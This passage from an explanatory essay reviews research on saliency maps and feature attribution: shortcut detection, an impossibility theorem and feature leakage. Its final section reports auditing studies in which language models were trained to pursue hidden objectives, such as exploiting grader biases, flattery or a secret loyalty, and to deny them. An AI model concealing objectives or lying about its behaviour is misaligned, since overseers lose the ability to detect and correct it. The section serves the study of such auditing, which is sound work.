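For BERT, gradient length was the best method or close to it on every dataset and shortcut, and its precision never fell below 0.87. For the LSTM, the best method depended on the shortcut. Integrated Gradients did best when the symbol needed a context, and gradient times input did best when the order mattered. Success on an easy shortcut also didn't reliably predict success on a harder one. With the LSTM on IMDB reviews, gradient times input found every symbol when the shortcut was a single symbol, but its precision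 was only 0.35 when the symbol needed a context.

Small choices in how to compute a score mattered as much as the choice of method. A text network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which must be reduced to one score. A gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but an average of zero, because the entries cancel. On SST2, ranking words by the average instead of the length lowered precision for BERT from at least 0.99 to below 0.46. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team in 2021 found single-word shortcuts only 12 to 13 percent of the time. Some published failures may therefore reflect a method's settings more than the method itself.

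These results count against a sweeping version of the general argument. A developer who looked at gradient lengths for BERT would see the same strange symbols ranked highest in many texts, and might well become suspicious even if nobody had warned her about them. But she would first have to choose the right method, and a method that worked on her last network could fail on the next. Bastings and colleagues recommend planting a shortcut of the kind that worries her and using whichever method finds it. To do this, she has to suspect a kind of shortcut, but not a particular word.

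The precision scores come only from networks that relied on the shortcut, so they don't measure how often a method would highlight a strange symbol that the network ignored. Each score also comes from a single trained network.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Experiments can test only some of the possible methods, but a theorem can cover a whole family. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, proved such a theorem for methods with two properties:

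- **Completeness.** As with Integrated Gradients, the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, which may be an average over several inputs.
- **Linearity.** If the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its own function were the whole model.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed a little from its current value. She sees only the attributions and has to choose between two possibilities, for example that the output responds to the feature or that it doesn't. Her sensitivity is the chance that she notices a response when there is one, and her specificity is the chance that she correctly reports no response. Both are worst-case figures over all the models she might be facing. The theorem states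 that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each and so reaches the same limit. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee her anything better.

Four models with a single feature show why. Each output is 0 when the feature is 0, which is the baseline, and follows straight lines between the values in the table. The feature's current value is 3. With only one feature, completeness forces its attribution to equal the output at 3 minus the output at 0:

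| Model | Output at 2 | Output at 3 | Attribution | If the feature rises slightly above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | Output stays the same |
| B | 0.67 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | Output falls |

An attribution of 1 is compatible with all three responses, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature whose attribution is 0. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels, since a model may respond to just one of them. Suppressor variables pose a different problem, because their attributions are correct but easy to misread.

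The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its current value and at least some baseline values lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about. An all-black baseline satisfies this for most bright pixels. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough that their behaviour near the current value places almost no limit on their behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this because they can represent piecewise linear functions like those in the table.

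The worst case may be rare, since training doesn't produce arbitrary networks. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this possibility with a family of simple curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For the baselines they consider, the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ differs from the sign of the slope there 25 to 50 percent of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could identify which features changed the output most when moved by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

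The image results have limited relevance to hospital tags, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature. A map could be useless for ranking single pixels by their effect and still show correctly that a region of several hundred pixels matters. The theorem also applies to groups of pixels, but it covers only one of the four attribution methods in the 2022 study, Integrated Gradients. It can't explain the poor results of the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Guided Backpropagation, because those methods do not satisfy completeness.

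The theorem leaves several approaches open. Attributions describe a linear model correctly. The plain gradient can reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature, although Integrated Gradients and SHAP cannot. Completeness also lets a developer measure exactly how much a tag on an X-ray changes the class score. If she computes Integrated Gradients for the tagged X-ray and uses the same X-ray without the tag as the baseline, the attributions within the tag add up to that change. But she must already know about the tag to do this, and she could get the same number by running the model on both X-rays and subtracting.

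Running the model many times also works in general. If the output can change at a rate of at most $L$, the user wants to detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ to changes of up to $\delta$, and she tries $n$ random values of the feature, she can achieve perfect specificity with

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five trials give a sensitivity of 92 percent for one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a ten-pixel watermark needs about 20,000 trials for a sensitivity above 90 percent. The required number of trials grows exponentially with the number of pixels. If each extra pixel multiplies it by the same factor, which fits their figure for ten, a twenty-pixel watermark would need about 200 million trials. Blind search is therefore impractical for a real tag.

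### How a model's training affects its gradients

The plain gradient can also mislead, although the theorem does not cover it. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which slightly alters each training picture to increase the loss as much as possible and teaches the network to classify the altered picture correctly.

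In their first test, they ranked the pixels of every picture by the size of their gradients. They made one copy of the dataset that kept only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another that kept only the bottom $k$ percent, then trained a new network on each. The score, called DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%)$$

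A good ranking should give a positive score, and a random one should average zero. For ordinary ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative when $k$ was below 40, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful to the new networks than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had much better scores, which were mostly positive. Results for ordinary networks depended on the data, since a simpler network trained on photographs of house numbers also had positive scores.

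This test shows which pixels a new network can learn from, and those may not be the pixels that the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each picture matters. Each picture has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless square pattern in every picture. The networks were right 99.99 percent of the time, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers.

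The gradients of the ordinary networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When Shah and colleagues trained new ordinary networks on pictures with the digit always at the top, the gradients of those networks also highlighted only the digit. The researchers call the problem feature leakage, meaning that the map for one picture also highlights places where the useful feature appears in other pictures.

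Suppose, for example, that a picture has five positions, one containing +1 or −1 and the others 0, and that the network chooses the class by adding up all five. The gradient is 1 at every position. It correctly shows that changing any of them would alter the score, but not which one produced it. Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for a very wide network with one hidden layer, whose gradient can have the same size at every position where the signal might appear and be zero where the signal never appears.

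For a hospital tag that can appear in any corner, an ordinary network's gradient might therefore highlight all four corners. A developer could find this puzzling, or notice that the model responds to places with no medical content. In the five-position example, multiplying the gradient by the input would leave only the correct position, but Shah and colleagues focused on plain gradients and left a similarly thorough study of other methods to future work.

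Their findings suggest that some failures come from how developers train a model rather than from how they explain it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) takes up this idea by combining adversarial training with a step that smooths the network's internal feature maps. These are the average ratings from its 65 graduate students, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the models' accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures:

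| Training | Map gives enough information | Trust in the classification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 80.8% |

The students preferred the cleaner maps, but they did not look for a fault, and no model in the study had a planted one. Their trust rose by about a point while accuracy fell by ten percentage points. This trust may have been partly justified, because the adversarially trained models resisted small deliberate alterations far better.

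Adversarial training doesn't help an engineer who has to judge a finished model. She could train a second model adversarially and inspect its maps, but that model might not use the same shortcut as the model the hospital plans to deploy.

### Planted defects in language models

Researchers have since applied the same design to language models, where the planted fault is a pattern of behaviour. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it had learned that automated graders reward, even when users would not want it. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing this objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found it, but the team that could only converse with the model did not. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into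 features that people can try to interpret, but a simpler search of the training data could have led to the same answer. The task may also have been unrealistically easy for teams with the data, because some training documents explicitly described the graders' biases.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested more models and tools. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, across 56 language models and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI agent investigated each model without knowing which behaviour it had, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent. Tools that examined the model's internals helped with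 some models but did worse overall than the best conversational tools, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent.

The agent knew there was a planted behaviour to find, so its task was easier than that of an engineer with no reason to suspect a fault. It also had ten guesses, so it could have found common faults such as flattery partly by listing likely candidates. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the tools would falsely indicate a fault in a sound model.

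Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce accurate evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes hardly used the tool, sometimes could not separate the evidence from noise, and sometimes failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. The image experiments showed a similar gap between what a trained detector could find in the saliency maps and what a person could find in the same maps.
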